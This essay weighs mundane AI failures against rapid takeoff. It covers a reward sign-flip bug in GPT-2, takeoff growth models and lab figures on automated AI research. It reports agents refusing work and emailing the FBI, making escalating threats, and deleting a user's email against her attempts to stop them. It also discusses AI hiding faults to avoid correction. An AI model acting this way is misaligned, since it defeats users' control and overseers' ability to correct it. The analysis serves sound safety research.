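# Mundane AI Failures and Rapid Takeoff: Which Poses the Greater Catastrophic Risk

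## The two claims and the terms they depend on

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether mundane failures or a rapid takeoff deserve more worry. A mundane failure is an ordinary malfunction, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a misread instruction. A rapid takeoff is a jump in AI capability so quick that governments, companies and the public have no time to react. The disagreement comes down to two claims. The first is that accidental or self-limiting failures are less dangerous than a rapid takeoff. The second is that serious harm does not require a takeoff, because one uncontrolled system that persists can cause it, even if it fails in ordinary ways.

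The answer affects where researchers and governments put their effort. If the first claim is right, the most important work must be finished before very capable systems exist, because there will be no second chance afterwards. If the second claim is right, much of the effort should go to ordinary safeguards, such as off switches that work, limits on what a program can access, and hospitals and power companies that can run for a month without their software. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay on an online forum (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more able than any person), argues that the people who worry most about AI think too little about disasters in which the AI is only slightly better than humans and the humans respond badly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents a less alarming view than either camp, treating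 AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy.

The two claims do not contradict each other as they stand. A war kills far more people than a car crash, but a crash can still kill a family. The claims conflict only if someone changes the second from a claim about serious harm to one about something much worse, so the exact terms matter a good deal.

### The basic terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model in its glossary as a computer program, often created by automatic learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent is a system that can act autonomously, for example by sending an email or running code itself instead of suggesting that a person do so. Misalignment is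 a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers or users intended.

A mundane failure is an ordinary engineering malfunction, such as a bug, misconfiguration, misreading of a task or badly chosen objective, with no strategy behind it and no rapid self-improvement. "Mundane" describes where the failure comes from, not how much damage it does or how skilled the system is. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that pursued a badly chosen objective very well. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players in a video game, but it did not behave as its designers wanted because the score was a poor stand-in for what they had in mind.

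A self-limiting failure is one whose effects tend to end it, because the system breaks down or runs out of resources, or because someone notices and switches it off. A small example is a program that fills its disk with error messages and crashes.

A stable uncontrolled system is one that keeps running although nobody can stop or correct it in time. The time available depends on what the system does. It is much less than an hour for software that runs ventilators, but may be a week for software that sends junk mail. Official documents use a similar term, "loss of control", whose definition has changed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects two earlier definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International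 AI Safety Report of 2025 was stricter, requiring that there be no clear path to regaining control. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also includes cases in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly. Systems that people could stop only at such a cost are a large part of what the second claim is about.

A system can meet these definitions without being clever or hostile. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, such as the food supply, even if no AI has gained control of anything and the AI involved is far less capable than a superintelligence. This usefully corrects the idea that only a superintelligent machine could escape human control.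 But it also makes loss of control fairly common (the paper says such scenarios have existed for a long time), so a loss of control in this sense is little indication of whether millions of lives are in danger.

A rapid takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability within days to months, too fast for institutions to respond along the way. One possible cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by doing AI research. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates speed from several other ideas that people include in the term "takeoff", and argues that serious risk can arise without any of them. His argument differs somewhat from the second claim because it concerns systems that make plans and seek power, rather than systems that only malfunction.

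### Three levels of severity

Serious harm means a large loss of life, money or essential services that society can recover from. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or the long-term loss of essential systems across many countries. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The second claim can be true at one of these levels and false at the next. Suppose a maintenance agent with a faulty instruction copies itself through a hospital group's computers and keeps deleting patient records, and nobody manages to remove it for two months. Patients die and the costs run to billions. The second claim then holds for serious harm, because one lasting system caused it without any takeoff. The same agent would cause a catastrophe only if the same software ran in many countries, it reached power or water as well as records, and the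 backups failed too. The catastrophe would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild, and nothing in the example suggests that.

Carlsmith builds steps of this kind into his argument. Three of his premises are that AI systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Each premise has its own probability, conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can accept the one about $1 trillion of damage and reject the later ones. Combining these with earlier premises about whether anyone builds such systems, Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. These figures apply to systems that seek power and not to mundane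 failures, but an argument about mundane failures also has to support each step separately.

A commenter on the low-competence essay applied the same thought to ordinary failures. The commenter argued that without runaway self-improvement, AI is much less likely to cause a disaster that kills everyone, but many possible disasters would still be big enough to disrupt chip factories or research laboratories while leaving survivors. This is a hunch with no model behind it, but anyone who wants to extend the second claim to extinction has to answer it.

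*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies cases of loss of control separately by severity and persistence. "Bounded" loss of control covers events that do great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The second claim, as worded above, needs only the bounded kind, while the first is persuasive mainly because of the strict kind. Two people can therefore argue about "loss of control" while each is right about a different category.

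### Cause, ending and speed

Arguments about AI failures often confuse three questions: whether a bug or a strategy caused the failure, whether the failure ends by itself, and how fast AI capability is rising at the time. The wording of the first claim combines two of these, since "accidental" describes the cause and "self-limiting" describes how the failure ends. The claim is close to obvious for failures that end by themselves, but harder to judge for accidents that don't.

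Such accidents also happen outside AI. Carlsmith contrasts the passive damage of a plane crash or a reactor meltdown with the damage from agents that work against the people trying to stop them. Nuclear contamination, he observes, is hard to clean up and hard to contain, but it is not trying to spread. His point is about causes, but contamination is also an example of a mundane failure that persists. He prefers to compare a misaligned and highly capable agent to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, but a virus has no plan either and persists because it copies itself.

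Failures in which an AI system acts strategically can end almost immediately. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a system tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and the laboratory notices and shuts it down.

The speed of AI progress describes the period in which a failure happens, so the same bug can occur whether AI is changing slowly or quickly. A rapid takeoff can also begin with a mundane mistake. Suppose that a company sets AI agents to design its next model and an engineer enters the wrong objective, with no scheming by anyone. If each model then helps to build its successor within days, the mistake passes into more and more capable systems before the engineer, who would have found it in a month, has time to do so.

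### A reward with the wrong sign

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 provides a real case for testing these questions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out to train GPT-2 to write in ways that people liked. This language model had 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by present standards. In one task, the model received a passage from a book and had to continue it in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers used these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a text. Then they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to push GPT-2 towards text with a high predicted score.

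A high score alone is not enough. With nothing to restrain it, the model drifts into strings that please the reward model and mean nothing; one sample from such a run contains the words "easily easily easily". So the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The language model is ρ before this training and π during it. The logarithm is large when π assigns high probability to text that is improbable under ρ. The penalty, called the "KL penalty" after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, therefore keeps the output close to natural language.

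Then somebody refactored the code, which means rewriting it without intending to change what it does, and the rewrite flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues remark that this would usually produce incoherent text. It is easy to see why: reverse the whole of R, and the model earns points for text that people dislike and also for text that is improbable, which soon leads to gibberish. But the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well, and the penalty went on doing its job. The simplest formula that fits their description is

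−r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Under the intended formula, the ideal model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With the reward reversed, this becomes ρ(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β), which is ordinary English weighted towards whatever people liked least. The labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was cheerful, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished. In the paper and in OpenAI's web article about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), they suggest a version of the Andon cord from Toyota's factories that would have let any labeller stop the training.

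The cause was a bug, and no strategy was involved. GPT-2's capability was not rising in any sense that matters here, since it was only getting better at one narrow and unwanted thing. An ordinary sign error tends to limit itself because it produces useless gibberish, but here the penalty kept the text fluent, and the run went on to its scheduled end. In a forum discussion of the case, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* ("hyperexistential" means worse than extinction), one participant argued that people would turn such a system off, as OpenAI had done. According to OpenAI's account, however, the run was over before the researchers noticed. The participant's broader point still holds, because output this lurid would have alarmed the first researcher to look at it.

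Suppose the same bug occurs in an agent with access to a company's email and bank account. Each action does its damage immediately, and that damage remains after the run ends. The low-competence essay recounts how a director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her real email. The agent started deleting her mail, and her attempts to call it off failed, so she had to run to her computer and stop it by hand. She lost some email, but the same delay would do far more damage if the agent were running part of a power grid.

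But a flipped sign is unlikely to lead to that outcome, because few people would deploy an agent that does the opposite of its job. A slightly wrong objective can pass tests that a reversed one would immediately fail. Carlsmith similarly worries less about systems that behave too badly to be useful than about systems that look attractive enough for people to use.

The effect of greater capability is harder to reason about. One participant in the forum discussion considered a system that starts out knowing nothing and learns from the reverse of the intended objective. They thought it would most likely fail to learn anything, and put the chance that it kills everyone before people notice at under one in a million. Another participant, who would have started at about 1 in 3,000, lowered that estimate by a factor of ten but remained uneasy, because some AI might learn faster than people expect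 or the people in charge might be negligent. These numbers are guesses. They rest on the argument that the bad aim will become apparent before the system becomes competent. GPT-2 does not fit that argument well, because it had learned English before the sign flipped and so produced fluent text. The more confident participant allowed that the bug could be dangerous in a system that already knows a great deal and then receives its goal as a separate part, but doubted that AI would work that way. A system that first learns about the world and then acquires its goals through further training falls somewhere between the two cases, and the one-in-a-million figure does not cover it.

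If a system understands its own situation, the cause of a failure can change while the failure is under way. The failure begins with a bug in the code. If the system can foresee that people will correct it, then on Carlsmith's argument it has a reason to look well behaved until they no longer can, and the failure then continues because the system is hiding it strategically. A rapid takeoff would shorten the period in which the system is faulty but still unable to hide it, leaving people less time to catch the fault.

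## Rapid takeoff and the time left for correction

Engineers make most machines safe by trial and error, and the argument for the first claim starts from that habit. It has four premises:

1. People correct ordinary failures by trial and error. Something breaks, they find out why, and they repair it or stop using it.
2. Correction takes time, and much of that time goes on human and institutional work that nobody can speed up very much.
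3. In a rapid takeoff, AI systems become far more capable between a failure and its correction.
4. A failure in a far more capable system does more harm, and people find it harder to undo.

If all four hold, a rapid takeoff poses the greatest risk, because people would face the worst failures with no chance to learn from earlier ones.

Few people dispute the first premise. Carlsmith expects AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to build less nuclear power. People disagree more about the later premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent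 control of a superintelligence is impossible. The two men agree about the current state of the technology and regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures, which are roughly the third and fourth premises above.

### How many doublings fit into one repair

Suppose a failure takes six months to notice and fix. If AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles 1.5 times before the fix arrives, and the newest systems are about 2.8 times as capable as the one that failed. If capability doubles every two weeks, it doubles 13 times in those six months, and the newest systems are about 8,000 times as capable. To keep the gap to 2.8 times at that pace, people would have to find and fix the failure within three weeks.

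Many failures don't take six months to surface. The researchers who accidentally trained GPT-2 to write obscene text discovered the mistake when they woke up. A twelve-hour delay is less than 4 per cent of a two-week doubling, so even a very rapid takeoff makes a fault that is obvious at a glance only slightly more dangerous. It adds a great deal of danger when faults take months to surface, as with an objective that is slightly off or an unexploited security hole.

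The arithmetic also leaves out what happens to the fault during those doublings. A company that replaces its model every month discards many bugs before anyone reports them. The 13 doublings matter if the fault carries over into the new systems, for example because the faulty model wrote their training data, or if new systems introduce faults faster than people can deal with them.

The second premise looks like the weakest of the four, because AI could speed up repairs too. Carlsmith expects a world with very capable AI to have much better means of detecting and containing bad behaviour, some of them built on AI. If repair time fell from six months to three weeks while the doubling time fell from four months to two weeks, people would be no further behind than before. Software companies might manage that, but a hospital that has to retrain its nurses or a parliament that has to pass a law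 probably would not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also say that regulators, courts and infrastructure might lag behind a sudden acceleration even if the technical work kept up.

### Which kind of takeoff the argument needs

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "takeoff". One is a fast takeoff, which is what the first claim is about. A discontinuous takeoff is much faster than anyone would have predicted from past trends. A concentrated takeoff leaves one company, state or AI system far ahead of everyone else. He lists the intelligence explosion separately, and distinguishes it from recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system keeps improving itself.

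Progress could be fast and still follow the existing trend, with a dozen companies level with each other and no feedback involved. The argument that a rapid takeoff leaves less time for correction depends only on speed. Discontinuity would make correction harder still, because people who trusted the trend would have prepared for the wrong date. Concentration would too, because fewer outsiders could step in when the leader's system fails. Feedback matters because it could cause the speed.

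Carlsmith thinks existential risk requires none of them, because his concern is whether people end up permanently without power, and many systems of similar ability could bring that about over years. If nearly all the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways, and those systems also run most of science and the economy, he thinks humans are in a precarious position however slowly the world got there. Slow progress gives people time, but they may use it badly. They might train away the behaviour they can see without changing the objective that causes it, or careful companies might lose business to careless ones.

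He agrees that a faster takeoff makes things worse, because people get less experience with failures, society has more upheaval to cope with, and a lead of a few months becomes a larger gap in capability. So his view is compatible with the first claim, read as a comparison of fast and slow transitions, and rules out only the stronger claim that a slow transition would be safe.

Extra months do help people get rid of a mundane bug because, unlike the power-seeking systems he has in mind, it isn't trying to survive until they stop looking for it. The first claim is therefore easier to defend when a rapid takeoff is compared with a mundane failure than when it is compared with a slow contest against systems that hide their aims.

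### When progress feeds on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does the research, each improvement in capability adds research effort, which produces more capability. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

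A simple growth model shows why. Write C for capability and E for research effort, and let

dC/dt = k · E^r

where k is a constant. If effort keeps doubling at a steady pace, this equation gives r doublings of capability for each doubling of effort. Now assume that AI does all the research and that effort rises in proportion to capability, so E can be replaced by C. Assume also that r stays constant and that the stock of chips doesn't grow. The growth rate of capability is then k · C^(r−1), and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.87 at r = 1.2 and about 1.15 at r = 0.8.

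If the first doubling takes four months, the later ones take this long:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2nd | 3.5 months | 4 months | 4.6 months |
| 6th | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 11th | 1 month | 4 months | 16 months |
| 16th | 2 weeks | 4 months | 32 months |
| All sixteen together | 28 months | 64 months | 220 months |

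At r = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. The equation reaches infinite capability after about 31 months, which is impossible, so one of the assumptions has to fail before then. (Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, and call the milder condition, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, "self-sustaining acceleration".)

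The table shows that delays in correction become a problem only late in the takeoff. A fault that appears in the first month and takes six months to fix spans about 1.6 doublings, hardly more than at a steady pace. If the same fault appears in month 25, the fix arrives after the date at which the equation breaks down. People could find their repairs fast enough for two years and too slow soon afterwards.

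The exact factors depend on where diminishing returns enter the model. If past progress makes new ideas harder to find, and doubling effort doubles the rate of discovery at any given moment, the factors become 0.89 and 1.19, but the threshold stays at r = 1.

### What stops the series

Something must eventually stop the acceleration, since a fixed stock of chips can't become infinitely capable. The number of doublings before then matters most. At r = 1.2, five doublings take about 15 months, compared with 20 at a steady pace, and few people would call that a takeoff. If the series continues to sixteen doublings, the last one takes two weeks.

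The computing needed for experiments is one likely limit on the speed of takeoff. AI researchers learn what works by training models and studying the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If experiments and ideas can't replace each other, r falls as ideas become plentiful.

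The parts of the work that AI doesn't improve also limit progress. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use the same amount of computing, and that AI makes one of them need almost none. The total falls by about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, even the best programmer can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then settles.

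Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues work out, capability equals the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute, multiplied by training compute. Under that formula, once algorithmic quality exceeds training compute, further improvements to algorithms do nothing until someone builds more data centres. The authors caution that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept getting larger computers.

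More chips would lift several of these limits, but Carlsmith points out that a semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars and that some trial and error depends on feedback from the physical world. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software alone from one that also improves chip technology and a third that includes the whole industrial base. The software loop could run on existing hardware, so it is the one that could plausibly be over within months. The wider loops could go on for longer, but they require physical construction, which would slow them down and give people more opportunities to notice and object. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to press figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

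### The evidence in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the present feedback loop is to the threshold. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms)

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both efficiency and inputs have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets the return at 1. It puts the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The middle quantity must then exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by around 15 per cent.

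They put the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent a point. The estimate spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude over the 16 points between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain over the same period. On these figures, AI research has a real feedback loop, at about 60 per cent of the strength needed to reach the threshold.

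The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on engineering tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. The first factor is also uncertain, since published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 2.5 times, for one stage of training at the largest scale, to 10 times for the whole process. If research inputs triple each year, those estimates imply a return to research between 0.8 and 2.1. If AI did all the research, and research effort rose in step with algorithmic efficiency, that return would be the r of the simple model. We can't yet tell from the data which column of the table applies, the one that speeds up or the one that slows down.

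Two of the authors work at METR, which evaluates the most advanced AI systems. In a research note, METR researchers (2026) call the calibration a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) summarizes a paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others. They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less. Their proposals include a speed limit on capability growth and the ability to shut down dangerous research experiments, both of which would leave more time for correction. Pachocki is chief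 scientist at OpenAI and Clark a co-founder of Anthropic, though they signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. It adds that the researchers accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

Much of the evidence on both sides consists of figures the laboratories publish about themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces one of OpenAI's charts. The other figures below come from Cunningham and colleagues and from GovAI's summary.

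| Laboratory | Its own figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI completed 26% of internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier | Share of work |
| Anthropic | About a fourfold productivity gain | Staff opinion |
| Anthropic | About 8 times as many lines of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Volume of code |
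| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64% of research decisions in April 2026; 2025 models managed 50% | Quality of choices |
| OpenAI | AI routinely completes research tasks that would take staff days (September 2026) | Type of task |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent running AI on internal coding grew 100-fold in six months (July 2026) | Spending |
| OpenAI | The median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Spending |

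These figures leave little doubt that AI has become a large part of AI research, but they don't show how much faster capability now grows, which the correction argument depends on. Writing eight times as much code doesn't amount to making eight times as much progress, and a researcher who spends $600 a day on agents may not get $600 worth of research from them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the public's reliance on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies for knowledge of the subject. This gap in public knowledge matters because outsiders can't help correct a failure in a system they don't know exists, and the gap may grow. In Field (2026), *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly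 for internal use, unseen by the public.

Outside checks have started, though. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure, and in November 2026 METR published an assessment after spending three months embedded at Anthropic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites that assessment as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress at the frontier. Until recently he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030.

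The companies' language changed in the same months. Anthropic warned in a filing for prospective shareholders that it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". thezvi's newsletter *AI #193* calls that sentence highly scary. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin described the company as getting onto a self-improvement "treadmill". By early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had published a record over time of how well its base models predict text and suggested using it to track the pace of progress.

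Research can accelerate dramatically without a takeoff, so none of this settles whether one has begun. Suppose AI makes research twice as fast and the speed then stays constant. Capability that doubled every four months now doubles every two, and a six-month repair spans three doublings instead of 1.5. That is a serious loss of time, but three doublings is still far fewer than 13. A takeoff requires the speed to keep rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and in which such feedback can begin before anybody sees progress accelerate. Feedback can also begin unnoticed in the simple model. At r = 1.2, the second doubling is only two weeks shorter than the first, which anyone measuring AI progress could easily miss.

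The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to advance rapidly on tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than on everything at once. This is only partly reassuring, because a narrow takeoff that left an AI system no better at running a hospital could still make it much better at breaking into the hospital's computers.

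### The human debugger

Some engineers doubt rapid takeoff on practical grounds. They argue that complicated machines almost never work on the first attempt, so an AI system that rewrites itself will sooner or later crash or get stuck in a loop, and a person will have to fix it. A system that needs a human debugger every time it fails can't outpace people.

Present systems give this objection some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the laboratories' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but do badly on complex debugging. If that weakness lasts, debugging is the sort of step that would hold up the rest.

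The usual reply is that a system as able as a human engineer can run as many copies, which can debug one another. Sceptics answer that the copies share the flaw, so they are poorly placed to fix it. Who is right depends on the flaw. A competent copy can use the error message and failed test from a crash to debug it, but a subtly wrong objective produces neither, and a copy with the same objective would find nothing to repair. Copies could therefore probably fix the faults that would halt the research but miss the ones that people most need to find.

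A takeoff also does not have to succeed at the first attempt. A laboratory's engineers can fix whatever broke and restart a failed run a hundred times, and only one run has to keep going. The engineers who raise the objection sensibly suggest putting traps in test environments to see whether a system tries anything dangerous. But a system that passes may behave differently after modifying itself many times, so the tests would have to continue throughout the takeoff and keep up with its pace.

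A takeoff can also meet the feedback condition while still relying on people, contrary to what the objection assumes. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration without any *growth* in human labour, so existing staff can keep working. If they still do the debugging, their work sets a minimum time for each round. If every doubling of capability needs two months of human repair work, a six-month failure can span at most three doublings. If it needs two weeks, the failure can span up to 13. Doing the repairs also gives people a regular chance to inspect the system and catch what the copies missed. They lose that chance if the repair work is automated, and a company in a hurry has strong reason to automate it next.

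## Why many failures stop by themselves, and when they do not

Slow repairs matter less if a failure ends before it does much damage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides AI project failures into benign and malignant ones. Somebody can try again after a benign failure, such as when a company runs out of money or its program never works well enough to be worth running. A malignant failure removes that chance by killing or permanently disempowering the people who would have tried again.

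Bostrom adds that a project must get most things right before it can fail malignantly, because only a powerful system could rule out further attempts. A weak system does limited damage when it malfunctions.

A failure that kills ten thousand people is "benign" in Bostrom's sense if the survivors can learn from it, so the word is an odd fit for some of what it covers. A benign failure also need not be self-limiting. The imaginary agent that deleted hospital records for two months would not have stopped by itself, yet society would get another try. A failure can also stop by itself too late, if the system does something irreversible before it crashes.

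A failure can end without catastrophe in four ways: the system breaks down; it runs out of money, computing power or access; people switch it off; or it tampers with its own reward and stops pursuing anything else. Each prevents catastrophe only under certain conditions.

### Breakdown over a long task

If a system gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the work, it will complete a thousand-step task about 37 per cent of the time. For a ten-thousand-step task, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. The same is true of harmful plans, so a system that can't run a small shop for a year probably can't run a secret campaign for a year either.

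*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how long AI agents could keep a simple business going. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Its tasks were easy: finding suppliers, ordering stock by email, setting prices and instructing a second program to fill the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But every model had runs that collapsed, and in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing.

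The collapses usually began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived and got an error. A person would have checked again later in the day. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving the account, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. It then refused to do any more work. An o3-mini agent began typing out its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

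Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these collapses. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation with the day the memory filled up (0.17), and GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory.

A breakdown ends a failure only if it disables whatever is doing the harm. The Sonnet and o3-mini failures limited themselves because the agents stopped affecting anything. In another run, a Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its stock once, too early, and accused a supplier of taking its money without delivering. Although its business had broken down, it could still email the supplier, and it did so every day with growing threats, until it was demanding more than $30,000 within one second. The supplier was simulated, so nobody suffered, but an agent able to file lawsuits or move money could have kept doing so in the same way.

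Recovery weakens this protection too. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up, wrote hundreds of despairing messages, and then noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again. Such recoveries were rare in early 2025, but newer models seldom need them in this kind of test. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* reports that by the time Opus 4.6 came out, Andon Labs, the company that runs the benchmark, said the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence. Opus 4.6 stood out for its skill at negotiating and pricing.

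The successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. On its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 over five runs, with a stated margin of $1,074, and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. These agents can keep a business running for a year even though they are still far from good at it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result.

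A harder test, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. It put each agent in charge of 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, with customer demand modelled on six months of sales records from a real vending company. Orders took three days to arrive, every visit to a machine cost money, and stock expired. Four of the five agents, a group that included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules. Shi and colleagues attribute this to infeasible actions, poor stock management and a failure to use feedback to make better decisions. An agent with these faults, like a mediocre human manager, could be left in charge for a long time.

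Agent breakdown was a fairly strong protection against failures in early 2025, but it is weaker now. It still protects against failures in tasks longer or messier than agents can manage. It never protected against harm that takes only one step, such as deleting a database.

### Running out of money, computing or access

Software needs a computer, electricity and usually an account that somebody has authorized. A failing system that earns nothing will lose these if nobody renews them. How long that takes depends mostly on how much money it has and how fast it spends it. A Vending-Bench agent with $500 that sells nothing and has no other expenses can pay a $2 daily fee for 250 days, or a $5 daily fee for 100 days. The agent goes bankrupt in the simulation after ten consecutive days without payment.

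Backlund and Petersson also removed the fee. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, and its agents repeatedly got stuck waiting for the next day. Bankruptcy could no longer end those runs, so they ended only at the message cap. AutoVend's charges are also low, since rent on the 20 machines is 80 yuan a day and the starting cash of 40,000 yuan would cover 500 days of it.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an AI agent with $1,000 to run an office kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent businesses and try to make money from them in the real world. The home page shows several of these with a handful of sales or none, and losses of $18 to $503. Failures this small end with little money lost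 if the owner stops paying.

The owner of a failing system may have reasons to keep paying for it, though. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs handed to an agent called Luna, along with $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. They want to find out what the agent can't do, and they could learn a lot from a failing shop. An ordinary company might keep a bad system for other reasons, such as having already dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

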